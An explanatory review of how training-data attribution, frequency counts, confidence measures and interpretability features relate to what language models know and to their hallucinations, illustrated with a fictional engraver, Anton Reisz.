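# Training-data attribution and what language models know they do not know

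## Factual recall, confidence and training-data attribution

Training-data attribution means estimating which training examples are responsible for a given output of a machine-learning model. Much of the recent interest in it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model learns from a corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model assigns high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. Nobody supplies a table of facts. Yet the finished model can answer many questions about the world with no document in front of it, an ability that researchers call factual recall. It also answers some such questions falsely, in the same fluent manner. These false answers, given as if they were true, are hallucinations.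 (The word has wider uses, for example for a summary that departs from the text it summarises, but factual recall involves no such text.)

A model can recall only what it learned in training, so the training data might show which of its answers are supported. The alternative is to use only the model, measuring how probable it makes its own answer or how much its answers vary between attempts. This usually takes much less compute, so anyone who proposes searching a corpus has to show that the search adds information these measures don't provide.

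### Three questions about one fact

Imagine a minor nineteenth-century engraver, Anton Reisz, born in Linz. Someone asks a language model for his birthplace. There are three things to find out about the model:

1. Did its training data contain the fact?
2. Did the model learn the fact?
3. Does the model signal, in its words, its probabilities or its internal state, whether it learned the fact?

Whether a fact is present in the data depends on what the text contains, but this can be unclear. The corpus might hold a page about Reisz that omits his birthplace, or a parish register that lists him under another spelling. Whether the model has learned the fact depends on what training did to the weights, and the usual test is behavioural. If the model answers "Linz" to the question in several wordings, and luck is an unlikely explanation, it has learned the fact. The signal concerns self-knowledge,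 meaning how well the model's own signals separate the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot.

The answers to these questions combine in more ways than people tend to allow for.

| In the data? | Learned? | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High | "Linz", rightly trusted |
| Yes | Yes | Low | "Linz", needlessly doubted or withheld |
| Yes | No | Low | An abstention, or a wrong town with a warning |
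| Yes | No | High | A hallucination, although the corpus held the answer |
| No | No | Low | An abstention, or a wrong town with a warning |
| No | No | High | A hallucination about a fact the corpus never held |

Two further cases fall outside the table. Reisz's birthplace might be missing from the training corpus, and a model might still answer "Linz" because his surname and the subjects of his engravings point to Upper Austria. That answer is correct, but it is an inference or a guess, not recall. Or the corpus might contain a genealogy site that places his birth in Graz. A model that repeats "Graz" is recalling its training data accurately and may be entirely confident, but its answer is wrong.

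A fact's presence in the training data does not mean that a model has learned it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested self-knowledge with 1,032 questions that have no definite answer, such as whether humanity is alone in the universe, and 2,337 that do. They thought it plausible that models had the knowledge to answer the second group, since Wikipedia covers those questions and models train on Wikipedia. Their results count against this. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 got 10.61% of the answerable questions right, and GPT-4, which they ran on a small sample, got 42.64%. Those models are long out of date, but the figures show that a model can fail to produce much of what its training data very probably contained. Recognising that a question has no answer is also a different skill from the one the Reisz question requires, because his birthplace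 is a definite fact and a model has to recognise that it lacks it.

### How often leading models answer wrongly instead of abstaining

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, measures learning and abstention separately. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Regardless of how much it knows, a model has a hallucination rate of 0% if it always abstains when it lacks the answer, and close to 100% if it always guesses.

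Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so a low rate is not evidence of wide knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so of the 21% of questions the model did not get right, it must have answered about 12% of the total wrongly. That gives a hallucination rate of about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding), which means that the most knowledgeable model on the list still gives a false answer more often than not when it lacks the right one.

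In earlier results on the benchmark's original question set, accuracy and abstention were only loosely related. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) reported in *AA-Omniscience* that Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, when the benchmark launched, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, almost two points higher than Claude Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6%. The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was four points more accurate than its predecessor and that its hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51%.

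These rates describe how models behave, which can differ from what they could signal about their answers. A developer can train a model to guess or to decline to answer, and a model that guesses freely may still have a good internal signal that its guess is poor. Testing for that signal requires a score for each answer and some idea of what the score should track.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's uncertainty is aleatoric when the question has several reasonable answers. Asked to name a town on the Danube, a model may reasonably divide its probability between Linz, Vienna and Budapest, and no amount of further training data would settle the matter. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a shortage of training data. A model may be unsure where Reisz was born, for example, but a few more documents about him would settle it. A tool for examining training data might therefore be able to detect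 epistemic uncertainty.

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, use a standard way of splitting the total. Write $\theta$ for a setting of all the model's weights, and $p$ for the probability that this setting gives to a particular answer. Many settings would fit the training data about equally well. Averaging over them,

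$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\,p(1-p)\,]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\,p\,]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is large when each setting gives an answer a probability near 0.5, and the epistemic term is large when that probability varies between settings. Suppose there are four settings. For the Danube question, all four give "Linz" a probability of 0.5, so the aleatoric term is 0.25 and the epistemic term is zero. For the Reisz question, two settings give "Linz" a probability of 1 and two give it 0, so the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is 0.25. The average probability is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a question with many answers from a gap in knowledge.

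A worse difficulty is that ordinary training produces only one setting of the weights and doesn't preserve the spread of possible settings. If that one setting happens to put all its probability on Graz, the model will be sure of a false answer, and there will be no other trained models whose disagreement could reveal the error. Methods for recovering epistemic uncertainty from a single model therefore rely on approximations. The split itself also relies on one, because it assumes that the trained model's prediction equals the average over all settings, which Grünefeld and colleagues concede is incorrect in practice. Low epistemic uncertainty also doesn't guarantee truth, since every setting will agree on an error that the corpus repeats often enough.

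### Confidence measures

A confidence measure is a score of how reliable an answer is, computed from the model alone, without the training corpus. Four such measures are the baselines that tools using the corpus have to beat.

The simplest is average log-probability. For a question $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, compute it as

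$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $t$. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the natural logarithms are −0.105 and −0.916 and the score is −0.51, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.6. Dividing by $n$ keeps long answers from looking bad merely because they are long. The measure costs almost nothing, as the model computes these probabilities anyway. Its weakness is that it scores a form of words. "Linz", "in Linz" and "Linz, Austria" make the same claim and compete for the same probability, so a model may look hesitant when it is only undecided about phrasing.

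Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), addresses this by working with meanings. One samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing (typically with a second model that checks whether each answer implies the other), and takes the entropy of the groups:

$$-\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of the probability, or simply of the samples, that falls in group $c$. Say that ten samples give Linz six times, Graz three times and Salzburg once. The entropy is 0.90. Had the six Linz answers come in three different wordings (three, two and one), an entropy over exact strings would have been 1.50, and the surplus would have reflected nothing but style. When all ten samples agree, semantic entropy is zero. That is also its blind spot, because a model that answers "Graz" ten times out of ten gets the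 same perfect score as one that answers "Linz" ten times.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes a score called P(True). The model is given the original question and a proposed answer, and is asked as a new question whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "true". This can work better than log-probability when judging an answer is easier than producing it. But the same weights produce and judge the answer, so an error in them may affect both.

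A probe is a small classifier, often as simple as a weighted sum, that predicts whether a model's answer is right from its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute on the way to an output. To train one, researchers collect questions and mark the model's answers right or wrong. A probe can detect a signal that never appears in the model's output text. Unlike the other three measures, however, it needs marked answers to learn from, and what it learns may apply only to them. Yin and colleagues raised this concern about an early probe, a "value head" trained by Kadavath's group, and expected problems when people used it on other subjects or tasks.

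### Comparing scores with AUROC

Researchers mostly compare such measures using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Here are six answers with their confidence scores, where correct answers are the positive cases.

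| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | Yes |
| B | 0.80 | No |
| C | 0.75 | Yes |
| D | 0.40 | Yes |
| E | 0.35 | No |
| F | 0.20 | No |

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives nine pairs. A ranks above all three wrong answers, while C and D each rank above E and F but below B. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78.

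AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it at 0.78, so a high AUROC does not mean that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Nor does it mean that a usable cut-off exists. Here, any threshold high enough to exclude B, the one confident error, also excludes C and D, two of the three correct answers.

The figure also depends on who marks the answers and how. Zhang and colleagues applied two rules. Under exact match, any answer that differs from every reference answer counts as a hallucination, so "Linz, Austria" is marked wrong if the reference is "Linz". Their looser rule marks an answer wrong only when its word overlap with the reference falls below a set level. The same score can have a different AUROC under each rule.

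### Tools that start from the training data

The data-side tools fall into three families, which differ first in what they require. Counting how often a name, a pair of names or a phrase occurs requires the corpus itself. Zhang and colleagues built a searchable index of 1.3 trillion tokens to do this, and chose the RedPajama models because both their weights and their training text are public, though they left out the books for copyright reasons. Membership inference judges from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It needs only the candidate text and, in most versions, the probabilities the model assigns to that text, so it can work without the corpus. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one training example had more or less weight. They require the most: the model's weights, its gradients (how the output and the training loss change as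 each weight changes) and the training examples to be scored. For most models, an outsider cannot meet these requirements. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that the true training data is typically unavailable even for models regarded as open.

Counts and membership scores concern whether something was in the data, while influence functions concern how the data affected the model, which is closer to learning. None of them measures the model's own signal, so experiments have to establish any link to self-knowledge.

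### Predicting a hallucination and explaining one

A tool predicts hallucinations if its score, computed without the correct answer, separates false answers from true ones on questions that weren't used to tune it. AUROC measures how well the score separates them, with 0.5 being chance. Average log-probability already does better than chance and takes almost no extra compute, so a useful predictor must either outperform it or improve predictions when combined with it.

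Explaining a hallucination means identifying something in the training data, or missing from it, that caused the false answer, so that the model would not have given that answer if the data had been different. The direct test is counterfactual retraining, which means retraining the model without the suspected examples and checking whether the answer changes. This is usually too expensive for a large model, so researchers use influence functions to try to estimate the result without retraining.

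Suppose the model gives Reisz's birthplace as Graz, when he was born in Linz, and his name appears only twice in the corpus. If models are usually wrong about people mentioned so rarely, the count is a sound warning, but it would have been the same had the model answered "Linz", and it doesn't show where "Graz" came from. An influence function might trace "Graz" to the biography of a printer with the same surname. If retraining without that biography makes "Graz" disappear, the biography explains the answer. It still wouldn't have helped as a warning, because correct answers also have influential documents behind them, and someone would have had to read this one and notice that it was about the wrong Reisz. The retrained model might well answer "Salzburg", because the biography only explains why the model chose Graz. Its failure to answer "Linz" has some other cause, perhaps that the corpus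 stated the fact only once or never.

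## How exposure in training data determines which facts a model learns

A corpus can mention Anton Reisz twice, once in an auction list and once in a caption, without giving a model any way to learn where he was born. A figure for exposure, meaning how often training text mentions something, is therefore useful only if the reader knows what the researcher counted. It might be mentions of one entity (Reisz), passages that mention two entities together (Reisz and Linz), or statements of the fact itself. Only the statements match what the model has to learn, but finding them requires interpreting every passage, so most researchers count passages that mention both entities as a stand-in.

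Co-occurrence counts can include text that doesn't state a fact and miss text that does. A review of an exhibition in Linz that included a Reisz engraving adds to the count without giving his birthplace. A biography with his name in the title and "he was born in Linz" forty lines later counts if the unit is a document, but not if it is a sentence. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), Christoph and colleagues record a fact whenever one sentence names both of its entities under any of their aliases. In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues match by document. When they checked the matched documents, most were broadly relevant to the question, but only a fraction could answer it.

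### Counting a phrase in trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus for each query would take far too long. A suffix array avoids this by sorting all the positions in the corpus once, in advance. It orders them alphabetically by suffix, the run of tokens from a position to the end of the text, so all the occurrences of any phrase end up next to each other. Here is the array for the six-token text "born in Linz died in Graz".

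| Row | Position in text | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | born in Linz died in Graz |
| 2 | 4 | died in Graz |
| 3 | 6 | Graz |
| 4 | 5 | in Graz |
| 5 | 2 | in Linz died in Graz |
| 6 | 3 | Linz died in Graz |

To count "in", a program finds the first and last rows that begin with it, here 4 and 5, and gets a count of two. It finds each of these rows by binary search, which halves the remaining rows at every step, so each search takes about 43 steps in an array of 5 trillion rows. The phrase can be any length, and nobody has to choose that length before building the index.

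The search engine infini-gram uses a 35-terabyte index for 5 trillion tokens, or 7 bytes per token (*Infini-gram*, 2024). A query to one of its public indexes takes about thirty milliseconds (*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, 2026). Counting how often two phrases occur together is harder because the engine has to combine two lists of positions. The phrases must be within 1,000 tokens of each other, and the count is only an estimate when either phrase occurs more than 500,000 times (*Counting Clues*, 2025).

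Those estimates can be badly wrong. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) describes a search of Dolma, an open training corpus, that found no co-occurrences for Italy and Rome or for Bulgaria and Sofia. With a higher sampling limit, the same index gave 896,384 and 541,362. A zero can also come from a server that is down or a query in the wrong format. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* guards against this by starting every batch with a sentence known to be in the corpus and discarding the batch if that sentence returns zero. Even a correct zero may only mean that the query was too long. A 140-word paragraph typically returns nothing, because small differences in formatting break an exact match. The index may also leave out part of the training data. The one for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, omits the separate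 mix of text used at the end of training.

Exact matching can undercount copies of a passage but cannot overcount them. With names it can do both, since "Buffalo" is a city, an animal and, informally, a football team. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by labelling each mention in English Wikipedia with the entity it refers to. The labels come from editors' hyperlinks, an entity-linking model that chooses between candidates for an ambiguous name, and a coreference model that connects "the team" or "his hometown" to an earlier name. Searching by label found more correct passages than searching for strings for 66.3% to 80.4% of entities, depending on the string-search method. Its precision stayed above 97% as the number of results grew, while that of the worst string search fell to 27%. Adding aliases to the string searches made them worse, because the extra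 false matches outweighed the extra true ones.

### The link between counts and accuracy

Most later studies build on *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues. They ran an entity linker over several training corpora and, for each question in two trivia benchmarks, counted the documents that mentioned both the question's main entity and the answer. On one benchmark, the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from about 25% for questions with ten such documents to above 55% for those with ten thousand.

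Later studies also find that models learn facts better when they appear more often in the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that a partly trained OLMo model recalls it. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found more hallucinations where the relevant knowledge was rarer in the training data. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, a probability of recall describes a group of facts with similar frequency. The model learns some facts in such a group and not others, so frequency predicts the recall of a single fact less well than the 0.93 correlation may suggest.

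How exposure is counted also matters. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on the labelled Wikipedia text and compared several indicators: mentions of the question's subject, mentions of the answer, Wikipedia page views for each, and passages that mention both the subject and the answer. The number of passages mentioning both tracked accuracy best, including for models trained on more than Wikipedia. Page views had been the usual measure of how well known an entity is, but readers' interest in a person does not closely reflect what a corpus says about them.

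Their models answered 66% of the questions whose two entities often occur together, but only 7.4% of all questions, because most of the test questions are about rare facts. Larger models did better on facts whose entities appear together in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on facts with fewer. Since the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, this may only show that a billion parameters is too few for the rare facts. The results do mean that the amount of exposure needed to learn a fact depends on the model.

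### Learning and forgetting during training

A model learns a fact gradually, over repeated encounters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises experiments in which researchers inserted invented facts into a training run and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each encounter raised the probability slightly, and the gain then decayed unless the fact appeared again. This suggests that the spacing of mentions matters as well as their number.

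Gottesman and colleagues knew which entities each training step contained, so they could directly observe how exposure affects what a model learns. They tested their largest model every 20,000 steps and recorded which facts it had gained or lost. The model learned frequent facts at a higher rate, but also forgot them at a higher rate. It forgot 5.2% of the facts with over a thousand co-occurrences in an interval, and learned 8% of those with between one and ten. The form of the mentions may explain part of this. Among frequent facts, those the model got right had a higher share of passages that named both entities instead of using terms like "he" or "the 47th president". The difference was small except for the most frequent facts. It is also only a correlation, because nobody has yet replaced the pronouns with names and retrained the model.

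Early exposure also seems to affect what a model can learn later. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) took 100 people and places from the Wikipedia pages in OLMo's training data and trained the finished model further on newer versions of those pages. The model repeatedly learned new facts about frequently mentioned entities and then forgot many of them, while its average loss kept falling. It learned little about rare entities, even though the new text covered them.

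In *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* (2025), Zucchet and colleagues trained models on synthetic biographies and found that accuracy develops in three phases. A model first learns which answers are common overall, such as the most common birthplaces. Its performance then plateaus while it forms the internal circuits for recall, and only afterwards does it learn which person was born in which town. Confident false answers about people who were not in the training data appear at the same time as this individual knowledge. Before the plateau ends, it makes sense for the model to spread probability over many towns for everyone. Once it can link a name to one particular town, it does so for unfamiliar names too. These hallucinations are therefore a by-product of learning to recall, and more training on other people would not obviously remove them.

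### A lower bound from facts seen once

Some errors of this sort are unavoidable, according to a statistical argument that Kalai and Vempala made for freely generated text in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it to questions and abstentions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, an old result about sampling. Suppose a corpus contains $N$ statements of people's birthdays, and $n_1$ of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that the person's birthday is missing from the rest of the corpus is $n_1/N$. A new statement from the same source relates to the corpus in almost the same way as the removed one relates to the rest, so the chance that it concerns a birthday missing from the corpus is also about $s = n_1/N$.

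For an uncovered birthday, a model can only guess, and a guess among 365 days is nearly always wrong. If the model nevertheless gives birthdays as readily as its training text does, its error rate must come close to $s$. In the 2025 version, roughly,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \delta - \varepsilon_N .$$

Here $m$ is the number of wrong answers available for each question, and $\varepsilon_N$ is a sampling term that shrinks as the corpus grows. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration on the question-and-answer pairs to which the model gives a probability above $1/m$. It is the difference between those pairs' share of the model's output and their share of text from the original source. Ordinary next-token training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if it were large, the model could fit the text better by raising or lowering those probabilities together.

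If the corpus holds 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only ones about their subject, then $s$ is 0.2. With 364 wrong days to choose from, $2/m$ is 0.0055, and if $\delta$ is 0.03, the bound is about 0.16, minus 0.01 or 0.02 for sampling. Roughly one in seven of the birthdays the model gives will be false. The model may have memorised the birthdays of all 20 million people seen once and made its errors about other people, because the 20 million figure is used only to estimate how much the corpus leaves out.

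The argument holds only if the facts are arbitrary, so that nothing else in the corpus helps a model guess them. Birthdays are nearly arbitrary, but birthplaces are not, because a surname or profession narrows them down. The questions must also come in the same proportions as in the training text, and a model would do worse on a quiz about obscure engravers. Most importantly, the argument applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. If developers then trained the model to say "I don't know" about every person whose birthday it never saw, it would abstain where the training text has birthdays, its $\delta$ would rise to about 0.2, and the bound would drop to zero. So a low hallucination rate in a model that has learned to abstain doesn't contradict the theorem.

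Because the result is a lower bound, it also does not account for errors on facts that the corpus states many times or states falsely. It gives an error rate for a whole class of questions but does not identify which ones are risky.

### Removing the mentions and training again

Document counts and accuracy might rise together without one causing the other. Questions about famous people may be easier, for example, or famous people may appear in better-written text. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by taking a sample of questions, deleting the documents that linked each question to its answer, and training a new model from scratch. Accuracy on those questions fell, most clearly where there had been many such documents. But the deletion removed about 30% of the corpus, and Nadkarni and colleagues point out that a cut that large also changes word frequencies and the mix of subjects.

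Nadkarni and colleagues made smaller changes to the training data. They used early checkpoints of OLMo 2, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, and selected facts that the model had learned between one checkpoint and the next. Then they went back to the earlier checkpoint, replaced some of the documents that followed, and repeated the training. When they replaced documents that mentioned both of a fact's entities, accuracy on the selected facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity stopped the learning completely, but required changing between 17.3% and 43.7% of the text. In both cases, accuracy on other facts barely changed. Moving co-occurrences of a fact's entities from later text to an earlier point also made the model learn the fact sooner.

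This is good evidence that mentions cause learning, and that documents containing both names are only part of the cause. The rest of the learning could come from text before the altered stretch, which the researchers did not change. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) filtered a complete corpus instead. They took a small model trained on English, continued its training on Persian text, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each paired with four deliberately similar wrong answers.

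| Persian training text | Tokens removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| No sentence naming both entities | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| No sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Subject named only in neutral filler sentences | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Random sentences removed, facts kept | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| No Persian training at all | – | 26.0% |

The random cut did no harm, so the amount of text cannot be the explanation. Deleting the sentences that name both entities had less than half the effect of deleting all mentions of the subject. To check whether the remaining correct answers came from English, Oji and colleagues looked at the facts the model got wrong in English. It still answered 30.1% of these correctly in Persian after the sentence-level cut, compared with 24.4% after every mention of the subject was deleted and 24.1% with no Persian training. They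 suspect that the model connects names across sentences, as a reader of the Reisz biography would.

Counting how often a single entity is mentioned can be a misleading way to measure a model's exposure to facts about it. Accuracy was lower with the filler sentences, which named the subject but gave no information about it, than with no mentions at all. Repetition of the same templates may account for some of that drop.

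In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried a more drastic intervention. They replaced the named people, places and organisations in a training corpus with placeholders, and compared the resulting models with others trained on the original text. Without a document to consult, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 40.3% on a test of simple facts after ordinary training and 3.8% after anonymised training. Part of this drop comes from the test itself, because Cohen and colleagues also anonymised the questions. A question about a named person becomes a question about a numbered one, whom no model could identify. The experiment shows that removing names suppresses recall, but it doesn't measure how many mentions a model needs to learn a fact.

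### Correct answers without a matched mention

Models get some facts right even when a search of the training data finds no mention of them. The search may have missed an alias or a pronoun, but a model can also be right without having read the fact. Christoph and colleagues point to answer priors and related facts as explanations.

An answer prior is a preference for certain answers regardless of whom the question is about. If most of the engravers in a corpus came from Vienna, "Vienna" is a decent guess for any engraver. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar et al., 2022) separates two shortcuts of this kind. A model may associate a phrase such as "was born in" with an answer and ignore the subject. It may also associate the subject with an answer and ignore what the question asks. The second shortcut would produce "Linz" as the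 birthplace of a man who was born in Graz and worked in Linz all his life.

A model can also guess a fact from a name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned this fact, or it may be guessing from a Swedish-sounding name. Oji and colleagues estimated how much such clues help by varying the wrong answers. An Iranian name, for example, is enough to choose Isfahan over Oslo, but not over Shiraz, which is also in Iran. With every Persian mention of the subject removed, the model scored 32.4% when the wrong answers were similar to the correct one and 42.4% when they were random.

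Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, showed that frequency itself can produce a preference for frequently mentioned entities. They trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models chose whichever country appeared more often in their training data, in this case France. This preference became much weaker when the researchers changed the corpus to mention all countries about equally often. Under the natural distribution, it never quite disappeared, and even late in training the models did better when the correct country was also the more frequent one. The same exposure that helps a model answer questions about France therefore makes "France" a more likely wrong answer to other questions. In a test on capital cities in *Language model capabilities fail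 in a shared, predictable order under compression*, between 2% and 11% of wrong answers named another capital on the list, usually one more frequent than the correct city.

Related facts are a more legitimate route to the same result. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls a fact entailed when it follows necessarily from others that one accepts. For example, a corpus that places Reisz's birth in a certain Linz parish but never mentions Austria still settles his country of birth, even though a count of "Reisz" with "Austria" would be zero.

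### How far a count can stand for knowledge

For a large group of facts, a co-occurrence count gives a fair estimate of how many the model has learned, if the matching is good and the model's capability is roughly known. The count is a much weaker guide to whether the model has learned a single fact, and better counting would only partly help. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated some stretches of training with the same text in the same order and got different results each time, which they attributed to noise from spreading the work over many processors. The repeated runs correctly answered only 78% to 90% of the selected multiple-choice questions, all of which the original run had just learned. Some of the original successes were probably luck, but repeating the same exposure did not reliably teach the model the same facts.

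A co-occurrence count also doesn't distinguish between encoding a fact and being able to recall it. Google researchers found that leading models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested but could not directly recall 26% to 34%, according to Search Engine Journal. Recall failed partly because of the order of the entities. A model that has read "Reisz was born in Linz" may fail when asked which engraver was born in Linz, though the co-occurrence count is the same in either direction. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar limit in models fine-tuned on narrative text, which could answer plain questions about the new facts but did poorly when they had to reverse a fact or combine it with another.

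A more modest use of counts is to decide which facts a model had a reasonable chance to learn. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates influence functions partly by filtering facts out of a corpus, includes only facts whose entities co-occur at least ten times, on the grounds that fewer mentions give the model too little evidence. This cut-off will exclude some facts that a model knows, since Gottesman and colleagues' model learned a few from fewer than ten mentions. Researchers still have to test the model to find out whether it learned a fact above the cut-off.

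## How models register what they know and do not know

Checking a model's answer shows whether it learned the fact, but too late to serve as a warning. A signal inside the model could give an earlier warning if it differed between facts the model has learned and facts it has not. Several research groups have found signals that seem to do this, but it is less clear what they respond to. If someone asks where Anton Reisz was born, a useful signal would have to reflect whether the model can recall his birthplace. A strong signal might instead reflect how often his name occurred in the training text, or whether the model can recall anything about him.

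### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such signals in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j .$$

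Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the $j$-th direction, and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present. For any one token, most of the $a_j$ are zero. Many directions correspond to something a person can name, and researchers call them features.

The test set held about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then read the hidden state at the last token of each name and compared how often each feature was active in the two groups:

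$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on which feature $j$ is active. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find one that worked for every kind of entity, they took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. The best features lay in the middle layers, from around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model.

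The unknown-entity feature is active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and also on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Every word in "20 Angry Men" is common, so the feature responds to more than rare words. It was also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The feature could be tracking either exposure to a name or recall, and these results fit both equally well because the two are correlated in ordinary text. The labels were based only on recall, so if Reisz's name occurred in a hundred auction lists but the model could recall nothing about him, he would count as unknown.

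### Making a model refuse or invent

To test whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of one feature's direction to the hidden state, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_j$, at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the instruction. With the unknown-entity direction added, the chat version of the smaller model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously refused to discuss. Refusals fell much further when they altered the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

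The dictionary came from the base model, yet its directions controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that training a model to decline questions uses a distinction it had already learned from predicting text. However, the pushes were about twice the usual length of the hidden state, and they did not always produce a refusal. Without a push, the model placed a player called Leo Barnhorst in Berlin. At $\alpha = 400$ it reported finding no information about him, but at 500, which was within the range the researchers used, it called him a professional soccer player.

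The features also affect recall. In later layers, certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) copy attributes from the name to the end of the question. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduces their attention even to a known name.

A feature for a name cannot distinguish an answerable question about Reisz from an unanswerable one, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that differ between right and wrong answers. They read the features just before the answer began and excluded refusals. The best one, in an earlier Gemma chat model, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This feature is more useful for catching hallucinations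 than the entity features, but its signal is considerably weaker.

### Refusal by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement for part of the model out of 30 million features and drew attribution graphs, which show how features raise or lower each other's activation as the model produces an output. (Attribution here is to parts of the model, not to training data.) They then tested the graphs by changing features in the real model.

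Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball. Nothing in the text suggests that sport, but a sentence of this form usually ends with one. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model replied that it could find no record of him. The graph for that reply has three parts:

1. Features that are active in any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model is disposed to refuse before it has processed the particular question.
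2. Features for unfamiliar names, which a name also seems to activate by default, push in the same direction.
3. Features for known entities and known answers inhibit both groups. Michael Jordan's name activates them and Batkin's does not.

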